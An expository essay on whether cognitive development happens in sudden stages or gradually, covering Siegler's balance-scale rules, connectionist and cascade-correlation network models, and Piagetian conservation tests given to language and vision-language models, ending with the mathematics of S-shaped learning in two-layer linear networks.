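A child who judges the amount of liquid by its height attends to one dimension and ignores another. The balance scale, a task that Piaget devised with his colleague Bärbel Inhelder, can lead children to make the same kind of error. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether children learning the task switch from one rule to another or change their knowledge gradually. The task is also a rare case in which researchers have given children and a neural network the same problems and looked for the same signs of a jump in both.

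### Siegler's four rules

The scale is a beam with evenly spaced pegs on each side of a pivot. An adult stacks equally heavy weights on one peg on each side while a pin holds the beam still. The child then says which side would go down without the pin, or whether the beam would stay level. To be right every time, the child has to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot and compare the two products, which physicists call torques.

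In 1976 Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules to solve balance-scale problems. In the table, "5 on peg 1" means five weights on the peg nearest the pivot.

| Rule | How the child decides | Left side | Right side | Child's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | By the number of weights alone | 5 on peg 1 | 5 on peg 3 | Level | Right goes down (5 against 15) |
| II | By the number of weights, or by distance if the numbers are equal | 3 on peg 3 | 5 on peg 1 | Right goes down | Left goes down (9 against 5) |
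| III | By both, guessing when they conflict | 2 on peg 4 | 4 on peg 2 | Any of the three | Level (8 against 8) |
| IV | By comparing the torques | 1 on peg 5 | 2 on peg 3 | Right goes down | Right goes down (5 against 6) |

In the last row, a child who added number and distance instead of multiplying them would compare 6 with 5 and wrongly choose the left. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes such shortcuts as common from about age 11.

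Siegler's test had 24 problems of six types, chosen so that each rule produces its own pattern of right and wrong answers. According to McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, about 90% of the children fitted one of the rules, with fewer than four exceptions each. Children up to about age seven typically used Rule I, and college students used Rule III or IV. As with conservation, progress can make a child's answers worse. When the side with more weights goes down even though its weights are closer to the pivot, Rules I and II always give the right answer, but a child who has advanced to Rule III guesses and is right a third of the time. Siegler found the same four rules on two similar tasks, but the rule a child used on one task did not reliably predict the rule that child used on another.

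### A second search for hysteresis

Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, tested whether the move from Rule I to Rule II is a jump as the cusp model defines it. The two rules give different answers only on what Siegler called distance items, where the numbers of weights are equal and the distances are not. Siegler had found that children who use Rule I often fail to notice distance, so the researchers used how easy it is to notice as one controlling variable and the number of weights as the other.

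Jansen and colleagues gave 314 children, aged six to ten, a paper test with nine items. The weights on the left stayed on the first peg, while those on the right moved out from the second peg to the sixth and back again, so the difference in distance went 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. A child who was right on only the fourth to seventh items would show hysteresis, switching to the correct answer at a difference of 4 and back to the wrong one only at 2. If the child had stayed correct to the end, the researchers would have called the pattern a sudden jump. A child might also switch at the same difference in both directions, which requires only that large differences are easier to notice than small ones.

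*A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) breaks down the answers of the 314 children. Of these, 100 used Rule I throughout, 102 used Rule II throughout, 26 showed a sudden jump, 7 showed hysteresis and 11 switched at the same distance difference in both directions. On control items, where only the shade of the weights changed, 9 children showed a sudden jump and none showed hysteresis. Some of the 26 jumps may therefore have come from seeing many similar problems in a row rather than from the growing distance.

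The children also took a short test before the nine items and another after them. On the five items that counted, a child using Rule I would score 1 and a child using Rule II would score 4. Scores on the first test had two peaks, with 52% of children scoring 1, 24% scoring 4, and only 13% scoring 2 or 3.

Jansen and van der Maas found every flag they looked for except divergence. They had expected children to keep more consistently to one rule or the other when each side held five weights than when it held one, because a larger stack draws more attention to weight. But scores on the two kinds of item did not differ reliably. They concluded from the other four flags, and from a second experiment with 302 children, that the transition is discontinuous.

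Their argument depends mostly on hysteresis, and seven cases in 314 is a small number. Random errors would produce some patterns that look like hysteresis and some that look like the reverse, with the switch back coming too early. In the clay-sausage test, the reverse pattern was the more common of the two. The published breakdown does not list reverse patterns separately, and any that occurred would be among the 50 children whose answers fitted none of the categories. Without that count, we can't tell whether the seven cases exceed what chance would produce.

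### A network that passes through the rules

By then the psychologist James McClelland had built a small neural network that learned the same task. The 1989 network has 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights (one to five) and each possible peg (one to five) on each side. To present a problem, the researcher sets four of these units to 1 and the rest to 0. This scheme doesn't indicate that three weights are more than two, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers and pegs from training.

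The inputs feed four hidden units, two of which receive only information about weight and two only information about distance. All four feed two output units, one for each side of the scale. If one output exceeds the other by more than a third, the researchers count the network's answer as that side going down. Otherwise they count it as "level". For example, outputs of 0.55 and 0.45 mean "level", and outputs of 0.70 and 0.30 mean that the first side goes down.

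There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible problems. McClelland assumed that children have more experience with differences in weight than with differences in distance, so he listed each problem with equal distances 5 times in one training set and 10 times in another. In the second set, the two sides differ in weight in 80% of the examples and in distance in only 29%. Because both sets contained every possible problem, this work shows how rule-like answers can develop but does not test generalisation to new problems. However, the network has only 54 adjustable values, far too few to store 625 answers separately.

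McClelland and Jenkins describe four training runs, each made up of rounds of 100 randomly chosen problems, with a 24-item test based on Siegler's after every round. For about the first 10 rounds, the network's outputs stayed close to 0.5 and it answered "level" to everything. After a brief transition, it answered by Rule I for a long period. It then became inconsistent on distance items, passed through Rule II, and settled into answers that mostly fitted Rule III and sometimes Rule IV. After the initial period, its answers fitted one of the four rules on 85% of the tests, close to the figure for children, although nobody had programmed any rule into it.

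Learning about each dimension was slow at first and then accelerated. When the connections from a hidden unit to the outputs are weak, the connections from the inputs to that unit have little effect on the answer, so training changes them very little. As each set of connections strengthens, training changes the other set faster.

The order in which the network learns the rules depends a good deal on McClelland's design. McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge that without the extra equal-distance problems the network would learn about weight and distance equally fast, and that the stages are much less clear if the hidden units do not process the two dimensions separately. Still, the simulation shows that a network can spend long periods on one rule and then move quickly to the next, even though the training procedure never changes and each learning step is small.

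### Readiness that does not show in the answers

Siegler found that two children who both use Rule I can differ in what they can learn. He had five- and eight-year-olds predict what the scale would do in a series of problems and then see the result. Distance problems helped both age groups, and most of these children moved to Rule II. Conflict problems, where one side has more weights and the other has its weights farther from the center, helped only the older children. The younger ones kept using Rule I or became inconsistent.

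Siegler also asked children to reproduce an arrangement of weights from memory. Younger Rule I users usually got the number of weights right but rarely put them on the correct pegs. After he taught them to register the positions, they too could learn from conflict problems.

McClelland and Jenkins found a similar difference within one training run. The network answered by Rule I after both 20 and 40 rounds. When they trained the 20-round version on conflict problems, its answers deteriorated until they were random. The 40-round version reached Rule II after one pass through the same problems. At round 20, the connections that carry distance were almost as random as at the start, so the conflict problems acted as contradictory evidence about weight. By round 40, those connections were organised but still too weak to push the outputs more than a third apart.

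Jenkins also simulated Siegler's teaching experiment with a slightly different network that at first answered perfectly by Rule I. Forty rounds of training on conflict problems did not change its answers. Jenkins then trained only its distance connections, to distinguish "further on the left", "further on the right" and "equal". This did not change its predictions about the scale, but when the network was then trained on the same conflict problems, it moved to Rule III. Its score rose from 0 to 50% on conflict problems where the side with the greater distance goes down, and fell from 100% to 75% on those where the side with more weights goes down.

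The network grows more sensitive to distance before any of its answers change, and an observer could detect this precursor. The raw outputs would help, because they can move apart while the scored answer remains "level". A short lesson on conflict problems would also help, because the two versions of the network respond to it so differently. Siegler's memory test served a similar purpose in children and did not require looking inside the learner. However, the network result compares only two points in training, and neither it nor Siegler's experiment shows how long a learner who is ready to change will take to do so without being taught.

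### Noise, attention and the missing flags

The Amsterdam researchers who had developed the tests based on catastrophe theory doubted that the network had stages. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations, applied these tests and found no evidence of stage transitions. A second study, on tasks in which the correct way to sort objects changes partway through, suggested to them that such networks learn links between particular inputs and responses rather than rules.

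A year later, in *Statistical test of the rule assessment methodology by latent class analysis*, Jansen and van der Maas reported another difference between the children and the network. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of groups whose members tend to give the same pattern of answers. It fit the answers of 484 schoolchildren well but did not fit the network's answers. Some of the groups of children used rules that Siegler had not proposed.

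Schapiro and McClelland then gave the network the items from the 2001 experiment. They trained ten copies from different random starting points and tested each after every round from 5 to 60, with a round now covering the whole training list. They treated the 560 test sessions as 560 children. The scores had two peaks in the same places as the children's, so two peaks can't be used to distinguish children who follow rules from a network that contains none. The network showed no hysteresis or sudden jumps.

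But this network could not have shown either of them, however abruptly it had learned. The researchers had frozen its connections during each test and its processing involved no randomness, so it always gave the same answer to the same item. If it was wrong at a difference of 2 when the differences were increasing, it was also wrong at 2 when they were decreasing. Hysteresis on the nine items requires a learner that changes during the few minutes of the test, whereas McClelland had built the network to study change over years. Thomas, McClelland and colleagues, who defend the network in *Dynamical and Connectionist Approaches to Development*, blame its failures on this simplification and not on the idea of gradual learning.

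Schapiro and McClelland added a little random noise to the input of each unit and a form of attention that works through a "gain", *g*. A hidden unit turns its total input into an activation of 1 / (1 + e^(−g × input)). Weight and distance have separate gains, which start every session at 1. Raising the gain for distance from 1 to 2 moves the activation for an input of 0.5 from 0.62 to 0.73, so the same difference in distance has more influence on the answer.

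Children in this test aren't told whether they are right, so the network had to adjust its gains without feedback. It treated its own answer as correct. For example, if its outputs were 0.83 for the left and 0.21 for the right, its answer was "left goes down", and it adjusted both gains to move the outputs toward 1 and 0. If the network starts to answer correctly when the difference in distance is large, this adjustment can make it more sensitive to distance, and it may keep answering correctly as the difference shrinks.

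| Pattern | Children (314) | Original network (560 sessions) | Extended network (1,680 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 7 (2.2%) | 0 | 34 (2.0%) |
| Sudden jump | 26 (8.3%) | 0 | 87 (5.2%) |
| Switch at the same difference both ways | 11 (3.5%) | 91 (16.3%) | 92 (5.5%) |
| Sudden jump on the control items | 9 (2.9%) | 0 | 7 (0.4%) |

Like the children, the extended network improved a little between the first short test and the second, and showed no divergence. The match is good, but Schapiro and McClelland had tried several other mechanisms and settings and kept those that fitted best. Their simulation shows that a mechanism with graded sensitivity to distance can produce these flags, but it is much weaker evidence that children's attention works this way.

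### Children who landed between the rules

Schapiro and McClelland argued that most of the children had changed gradually too. Among the 298 children who completed both short tests, 54 moved from a score of 1, which indicates Rule I, to a higher score. If they had switched to Rule II, most should have scored 4, but 31 of the 54 (57%) scored 2 or 3. Twenty went straight to 4, and three reached 5. In the extended network, 65 sessions improved from a score of 1. Of these, 58 (89%) moved to 2 or 3, and only seven went straight to 4.

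A child who has fully adopted Rule II can still make mistakes, so a middling score doesn't necessarily show partial sensitivity to distance. Jansen and van der Maas estimated from the second test that Rule II users got each distance item right 84% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of them would get all three distance items right (0.84³ ≈ 0.59), and most of the others would score 2 or 3. Mistakes could therefore explain a large part of the 57%. However, the estimate assumes that children fall into distinct groups, so some of the apparent mistakes may reflect the graded sensitivity that Schapiro and McClelland propose.

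The sudden jumps also look smaller when we examine them one by one. Thirteen of the 26 children who showed one were wrong only on the first item, where the difference in distance was 1. A slight increase in sensitivity to distance would produce that pattern, and so would one careless mistake by a child who already used Rule II. The hysteresis was mostly small too. In six of the seven cases, the points of switching up and switching down were only one or two steps apart.

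Other jumps are harder to explain as small changes. Eleven children did not switch until the difference reached 4 or 5, and then stayed correct back down to 1. The extended network, which could be tested only up to a difference of 4, never showed a sudden jump that late. Twenty of the 54 improving children (37%) went straight from 1 to 4 between the short tests, compared with 11% of the improving network sessions. Adding more noise to the network did not raise its share. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may have switched abruptly, perhaps by adopting an explicit rule, but regard such cases as exceptions.

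Other versions of the task also suggest graded sensitivity. When researchers let people adjust the weights on one side until they expected the beam to balance, the influence of distance increased between the ages of 9 and 20. But McClelland and Jenkins point out that this is a group average, which could hide abrupt switches in individuals.

### The reply from the rule-based side

Much of the rule-based side's reply was already in print when the extended network appeared. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007) examined cascade-correlation networks, which add hidden units as they learn. They concluded that these networks never mastered torque and that they acquired some rules that nobody had seen in people. In their view, it is not enough for a network to imitate the main stages if it also passes through stages that children do not have.

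The second of these findings depends on latent class analysis. Shultz and Takane (2007) objected in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task* that this method tends to find small, unreliable groups that are difficult to interpret, and recommended discarding these groups. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen replied in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* that Siegler's scoring is a very restricted form of latent class analysis, and that the weaknesses of latent class analysis are less serious than Shultz and Takane suggest.

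Schapiro and McClelland later showed that results can depend heavily on how researchers set up the method. Jansen and van der Maas had derived separate groups for each of the two short tests. With separate groups, the share of Rule II users fell from 39% to 32%, although the children's scores had gone up. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the same groups to both tests, the share rose, either from 39% to 50% or from 24% to 32%, depending on which set they used.

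Jansen and colleagues ran an experiment with 420 children, some of whom saw distance items in which the difference gradually increased. Among those who began with Rule I, an estimated 46% moved to Rule II, and showing them the correct answers made no detectable difference. Only about 6% of Rule I users who saw control items without feedback moved to Rule II. This supports Siegler's idea that Rule I users don't advance because they don't notice distance. The result is weaker evidence about how abruptly they change, because the statistical model sorted every child into one of a few groups and had no group for children who were partly sensitive to distance.

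The same researchers think the move from Rule I to Rule II is discontinuous, but they concede that the move from Rule II to Rule III looks gradual, since children alternate between those two rules, which differ mainly in how often the child considers distance. A developmental sequence can therefore include both sudden and gradual changes, so one jump does not justify expecting another at the next stage.

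The Amsterdam group moved further towards its critics' position in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015). The study compared the answers of 779 children and adolescents on a paper test with those of 808 children in an online game, which gave feedback and rewards and allowed 20 seconds per problem. A model with distinct rules best fitted the paper test. The best model for the game was a hybrid, in which children fell into groups but also did better when the two torques were further apart. About 36% of the paper-test group responded only to the number of weights, compared with 4% of the children in the game.

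The group had previously held that the gap between the torques matters only when it is extreme. Hofman and colleagues found that smaller gaps matter too, and called for an account that combines rules with graded weighing of the two dimensions. They suspect that the time limit and feedback encouraged children to weigh the dimensions instead of following a rule, but the children in the game were also younger, and many had played hundreds of rounds before the study began. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had used only one of the two tests would have reached a different conclusion about how children solve the problem.

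### What the flags can show about mechanism

Both sides accept that the underlying causes can change smoothly, but they disagree about whether a child can be partly sensitive to distance for any length of time. Two-peaked scores cannot resolve this disagreement, because the original network produced them while its sensitivity to distance grew gradually.

Hysteresis shows that a child's answer depends on what has just happened as well as on the item itself, but it does not show what carries that influence. In the extended network, it was graded attention. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, 2003) had already proposed a model in which a child either uses distance or ignores it. Distance comes to mind once the difference in distance is large enough, and each use makes it easier to bring to mind again. If this boost is small,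 the child switches at the same difference whether the difference is growing or shrinking. A medium boost produces hysteresis, and a large one produces a sudden jump. An all-or-none mechanism and a graded one can thus produce the same three patterns.

Another of Schapiro and McClelland's trial versions produced hysteresis and sudden jumps while its overall performance got worse. In that version, the network changed its connections after every answer as if the answer had been correct. Every item in the hysteresis test had the greater distance on the right, so the network developed a habit of answering "right". It then did badly on the second short test, where the greater distance was on the left. The children improved on that test, so a habit like this is unlikely to explain the behavior of most of them. Still, the example shows that hysteresis and sudden jumps can both appear in a learner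 that has understood nothing new.

Better evidence would come from how long the new answers last. Schapiro and McClelland assume that attention returns to its starting value after each session, so a child who improved only through attention should slip back after a break, while a child who has adopted a new rule should not. When Jansen and colleagues tested their 420 children again after two weeks, about 55% answered by Rule II, up from about 30% at the start. That suggests lasting change in many children, but the figure combines those who had received feedback with those who had not, and only results from those without feedback would test the attention account.

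Other networks can jump, even though the original one showed no hysteresis. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, argue that a true stage transition requires a bifurcation, a point at which a resting state appears or disappears, as the valleys do in the cusp model. They studied a network that sorts patterns into categories and whose units excite and inhibit one another until their activity settles. As they gradually changed how far the inhibition reached, the network moved from a state in which one unit represents each category to states in which several units together do, with bifurcations in between. They found these bifurcations by calculating the network's resting states directly, which researchers cannot do for a child.

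## Networks given other tests designed for children

McClelland's balance-scale network had four hidden units throughout training. Thomas Shultz, a psychologist at McGill University, used networks that add hidden units as they learn, and tested them on conservation as well as the balance scale. The networks add each unit all at once, so researchers can check whether a sudden change inside a learner produces a sudden change in its answers.

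### A network that adds units as it learns

In cascade-correlation, as Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) explain in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, the network starts with no hidden units, and its inputs connect directly to its outputs. Training adjusts these connections to reduce the error. When the error stops falling, the algorithm freezes the network and trains a pool of candidate units outside it, adjusting each candidate's incoming weights until its activity correlates as strongly as possible with the network's remaining errors. The algorithm then adds the best candidate to the network, discards the rest, and resumes adjusting the connections into the outputs.

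A network whose output adds up its inputs might give answers that are 0.4 too high on two problems and 0.4 too low on two others. A candidate unit whose activity is 1 on the first two problems and 0 on the others tracks these errors perfectly. Once it joins the network, giving it a weight of −0.8 and adding a constant of 0.4 to the output cancels all four errors. The new unit can help quickly because it learned to track the network's errors before it had any influence on the answers.

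In *Developmental Transitions*, a book chapter, Shultz matches the steps of this algorithm to the terms in which Piaget described change.

| Piaget's term | Rough meaning | Counterpart in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Fitting new information into existing understanding | Calculating an answer without changing any weights |
| Accommodation | Adapting one's understanding to the information | Adjusting the weights into the outputs |
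| Conflict | A mismatch between expectation and result | Error |
| Equilibrium | A balance, which may be temporary | Error that has stopped falling |
| Reflective abstraction | Reorganising what one knows at a higher level | Adding a hidden unit |

Shultz arrived at this mapping after some failed attempts, and engineers had designed the algorithm without Piaget in mind. The table gives Piaget's rather vague terms a definite meaning, but it isn't evidence that children's minds work this way.

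### A jump on number conservation

Shultz's conservation task used two rows of objects, one of which then changed. The network received the length and density of both rows before and after the change, which row had changed, and how. It had to work out which row now had more objects, or whether they had the same number. The number of objects in a row was its length times its density, so a row of length 4 and density 3 had 12 objects. The rows could be unequal from the start, so a network could not succeed by always answering "equal".

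Each network trained on 420 of the 600 possible problems and was tested on 100 others. By the end, the networks solved nearly all the training problems and an average of 95% of the test problems, so they had generalised. In the run that Shultz presents as typical, the score rose suddenly after the network added its second hidden unit. A regression analysis showed a large, sudden jump across the networks, which Shultz compares to the jump in children's records. The networks relied at first mainly on the length of the rows, and later on which row had changed and how.

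The published learning curve omits the periods when candidate units were being trained. The network's answers cannot change during those periods, but a candidate's correlation with the remaining errors can increase, and an observer could use that increase as an early sign of sudden improvement. The sign would be imperfect, because the sudden improvement came after the second unit was added, not the first.

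Shultz also gave the problems to C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules. It got 35% of the test problems right, and 100% after Shultz recoded the inputs to indicate which row was longer and which was denser. However, none of its rules used information about what had been done to the rows. One rule was that a row that starts out longer and ends up shorter has more objects, which happened to be true of every problem in the set. So a learner can get a perfect score on unseen conservation problems without using the idea that only adding or removing objects changes their number.

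The jump in Shultz's networks may be a poor guide to networks of a fixed size. Language models normally keep the same number of weights throughout training, so nothing in their training resembles the arrival of a new unit. Shultz argues that adding a unit differs from training one that starts with tiny weights, because even small random weights pass on some activity and affect how the other weights change, while a candidate unit outside the network does neither. Shultz calls changing weights "learning" and adding units "development". Fixed networks can also change quickly, as McClelland's did when its connections strengthened one another, but this needs a different explanation.

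Adding units doesn't guarantee a sharp transition either. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt trained 16 such networks on the balance scale, and 11 went through Siegler's four rules in order. The networks usually went back and forth between two rules before settling on the more advanced one. As in McClelland's work, the order depended on the training problems, about 90% of which had weights at equal distances from the fulcrum. Without that bias, the networks skipped the first two rules.

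### Do networks learn physics in the same order as infants?

Babies also acquire physical concepts in a fairly regular order, according to the psychologist Renée Baillargeon. At three months they expect a block to stay up if it touches another block at all. At about five months they expect it to stay up only if it is on top. By six and a half months they consider how much of it rests on the block below, and by about a year they also consider the upper block's shape. Psychologists infer this from how long babies look at impossible events, such as a block that stays up without support.

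Binz and Endres (2019), in *Emulating Human Developmental Stages with Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked whether networks acquire such concepts in the same order. A Bayesian network learns a range of plausible values for each weight, starting from a prior, which is an assumption about the weights before any data arrive. Training maximises a quantity with two parts:

(how well the weights explain the examples) − (how far they depart from the prior)

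Only the first part grows with the number of examples. If the network fits each example equally well on average, the first part is 32 times as large with 8,192 examples as with 256. Binz and Endres chose a prior that favours simple solutions, so a network needs more data before it learns a complicated one. They treated the amount of data as the network's age.

In one task, the network saw a cylinder next to a screen and predicted whether the cylinder would be visible as it passed behind. If the whole middle of the screen was missing, the network made few errors after more than 512 training examples. It needed several thousand if only the bottom was missing, and the most if only the top was missing. Infants master the three cases in the same order, between two and a half and three and a half months of age. The match with infants was weaker for block support. The network learned the two easier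 rules before the two harder ones, but it learned the harder two at almost the same time, whereas infants learn them about six months apart.

The third task was to judge which of two pictures contained more objects. The researchers measured the smallest ratio between the two counts that a learner could judge correctly three times out of four. This ratio fell from 1.53 at age three to 1.18 at age six, and was 1.11 in adults. The networks also improved as they received more data, and both sets of results fit a smooth exponential curve. But the human curve has only five points, each an average for an age group, so it cannot show whether individual children improved smoothly.

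None of these comparisons follows one network as it learns. Binz and Endres trained a separate network to completion for each amount of data, so their results would not show a sudden improvement within any one training run.

### A match that did not hold up

Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, followed a single network through its training. They trained it to predict what would come next in 100,000 short videos of two blocks. After each epoch (one pass through the videos), they showed it a possible and an impossible video for each of the four support rules. They measured its "surprise" as how much each new frame changed its internal estimate of the scene. The extra surprise at the impossible video grew fastest for the contact rule (a slope of 0.390 per epoch), followed by type of contact (0.261), amount of overlap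 (0.170) and shape (0.059). The researchers concluded that the network learned the rules in the same order as infants.

A year later, the same three researchers reached the opposite conclusion in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2023). They used the same type of network but tested it with 80 pairs of videos for each rule and added two other kinds of event. The network learned three of the four support rules, all at roughly the same rate. Its second-best score was on shape, the rule that infants learn last. It also learned three rules about hidden objects at about the same time. In collisions, infants at first expect a stationary object to move equally far whatever the size of the object that hits it, and later expect tall objects not to move at all. The network never made either error. Networks with different limits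 on how much information they could carry from frame to frame did not reproduce the infants' order either.

The later paper does not discuss why the 2022 result disappeared. The change in how surprise was calculated is probably not the reason, because the researchers repeated the 2023 analysis with the earlier measure and found only slight differences. A more likely explanation is that the first study used a single pair of videos per rule and treated the slope as a sign of how early the network learned. If the extra surprise grows steadily from 0 to 40 for one rule and from 0 to 10 for another over the same 100 epochs, the slopes are 0.4 and 0.1, even though the network learned both rules on the same schedule. The slopes might differ like this because some violations change more of the picture than others. The 2023 study avoided this problem by counting the pairs in which the impossible video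 was more surprising.

The later result deserves more weight because it uses many more test videos and covers more concepts. It doesn't refute Binz and Endres, because they used simpler images, told their networks the correct answers and varied the amount of data. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues acknowledge not knowing which of the differences between the two studies matters. They suspect that infants come to see tall objects as immovable by crawling among walls and furniture, which was not part of their network's training.

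### The same order does not mean the same suddenness

Two learners can acquire skills in the same order but have learning curves with different shapes. If one skill reaches the passing score after 1,000 steps and another after 3,000, the second skill's score may have risen all along or stayed flat until step 2,900.

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) tested whether language models learn grammar in the same order as children, and whether they learn it in separate stages. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from scratch, each with a different seed, and tested their grammar every 100 steps. Each question compared the probability the model gave to a correct sentence with the probability it gave to an incorrect one. Children acquire simple sentences, questions and relative clauses in a fixed order, and 46 of the 48 models followed it. But the models showed no separate stages.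 Across all the grammar tests that they eventually passed, 95% of scores were already rising within the first 300 steps, including those that took longest to finish.

All 48 models read the same text, so they may agree only because simple sentences are more common in it. The models also hadn't fully learned the third skill. They did no better than chance when the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject, which suggests that they were matching the verb to the nearest noun. The evidence on children came from speech samples from 54 children of different ages, with each skill recorded as present or absent, so it cannot show how abruptly any one child learned.

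Other comparisons find that even the order of learning differs between children and models. *DevBench* (2024), a set of language tests for both, cites earlier work by Chang and Bergen, who found that different features of a word predict when a child learns it and when a language model does.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested their network often enough to look for jumps longer than an epoch, but they smoothed their published curves over ten epochs, or about 31,000 training steps. They found that the network learned several rules at the same rate, though it could still have learned them in short jumps that the smoothing would hide.

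### Conservation tests for AI models

Researchers have also given Piaget's tasks to finished AI models. *CogLM* (2024) used text questions based on Piaget's theory and rated GPT-4 as comparable to a 20-year-old. *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that accept both images and text. Its benchmark, ConserveBench, has 365 items on number, length, solid quantity and liquid. Some items show three pictures of an object, taken before, during and after a change. Others show only the final arrangement, and the model has to compare the amounts.

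OpenAI's GPT-4o got 97.44% of the first kind right and 31.22% of the second. When it misjudged the number of objects in two rows, it always chose the more tightly packed row, while children typically choose the longer one. The researchers concluded that such models know the law of conservation but do not understand quantity. But the high score is weak evidence that they know the law, because the amount stayed the same in every item that showed a change. A model that always answered "the same" would have scored 100% on those items.

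*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrected this flaw. The researchers filmed 192 transformations that leave the amount unchanged and 192 matching ones that change it. For example, an experimenter spreads out a row of coins, and in the matching video also adds a coin. In another pair, the experimenter pours all the liquid into a second glass in one video and leaves some behind in the other. The researchers showed 112 models 3 to 16 frames from each video and asked whether the amounts were the same. Six people answered some of the questions. The last row of the table shows what a model would score if it ignored the videos.

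| Who answered | Amount unchanged | Amount changed | Both videos in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Always answering "the same" | 100% | 0% | 0% |

InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, with only about a billion weights, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the videos most like Piaget's test by almost always answering "the same". That strategy averages 50% across the two kinds of video, and only 19 of the 112 models did better. Van der Maas and Molenaar included unequal amounts in their test to guard against the same problem in children.

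Luo and colleagues report that only three models beat chance on pairs of videos, but they set chance at 33.3%. Someone guessing among three answers would get both videos right one time in nine, or 11%. GPT-5 scored well above that, although far below people. The leading models in the test date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### What a finished model's score leaves out

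Conservation tasks and their correct answers appear in psychology textbooks, which are likely to be in the training data of any large language model. A model could therefore answer correctly because it has read the answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that this is hard to prove, because companies seldom disclose their training data. New questions help only if they differ substantially from familiar ones, since a minor variation, such as a new film of somebody pouring water, may be nearly as easy to answer from memory.

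Luo and colleagues tested how far the wording of the questions alone suggests the answer. They replaced every video frame with a blank white image and put the same questions to 62 models. The models chose "the same" about 86% of the time on the conservation questions, compared with about 60% with the videos. The models might have learned this answer from descriptions of Piaget's experiments, or they might have been biased toward "yes", because "Yes, they are the same" was the only answer that began with that word. Either way, a correct answer to the standard task is weak evidence that a model followed what happened to the liquid.

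Even a perfect test of a finished model would not show how suddenly it gained the ability. The score is a single point on the model's learning curve, and the same score could follow steady improvement, one late jump or several small ones. Comparing finished models of different sizes does not show the rest of the curve either, and Luo and colleagues found that size explained only about 2% of the variation in scores when the amount was unchanged and 24% when it changed. A rating like the one in *CogLM* also does not imply that GPT-4 was once comparable to a seven-year-old. *CogLM* acknowledges that it did not test models at different stages of training.

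To find out, researchers would have to give the paired videos to copies of one model saved at many points in its training. *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models* (2025) notes that such copies are usually unavailable, although some open projects now publish them. It also warns that an apparent developmental sequence may only reflect the order of the training data. If most of the relevant text came late, the score could rise late for that reason alone. Researchers could check this by retraining the model on the same data in a different order and seeing whether the score rises at a different point.

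## Why small training steps can produce a sudden change

Researchers usually have to test a network many times during training to see the shape of its learning curve, but for one simple kind of network they can calculate the whole curve before training starts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Central to their theory is an effect also found in McClelland's earlier balance-scale network, in which two layers of connections strengthened each other. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used the equations to explain how children might learn about living things.

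The network is linear, meaning each unit adds up its weighted inputs. It has two layers of weights, one from the inputs to the hidden units and one from the hidden units to the outputs. A single layer of weights could give the same answers, so the second layer changes only how the network learns.

### Splitting facts into distinctions

In the smallest example, the network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property. The two animals can move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. These facts make a grid of seven properties by four items, with a 1 where an item has the property and a 0 where it doesn't.

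Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the grid into a sum of simpler patterns. Each pattern links a set of items to the properties that go with them, and its strength, *s*, measures how much of the grid it accounts for. The strongest pattern is what all four items have in common (*s* = 2.65). The distinction between animals and plants is second (1.73), followed by the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose (1 each). The animal-plant distinction is stronger than the last two because it involves all four items and six of the seven properties.

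### Why two layers start slowly

Each distinction has to pass through both layers of weights. If its strength is *c* in the first layer and *d* in the second, the network's output reflects the product, *a* = *cd*. The network has fully learned the distinction when *a* reaches *s*. Training changes the two strengths at these rates:

dc/dt = d(s − cd)/T and dd/dt = c(s − cd)/T

Here *t* is training time, and *T* sets the time scale. Each rate includes the strength in the other layer, so while both strengths are tiny, both grow very slowly. If *c* and *d* start equal, they stay equal, and their product follows a single equation:

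da/dt = (2/T) a (s − a)

The factor (s − a) is what the network still has to learn, and the factor *a* is what it has learned already. With *s* = 1, *a* grows at a rate of only 0.002 per *T* when it is 0.001, although nearly everything remains to be learned. At *a* = 0.5 it grows 250 times as fast, and it slows down again as it approaches 1. The solution is an S-shaped curve, where *a*₀ is the starting value:

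a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/T))

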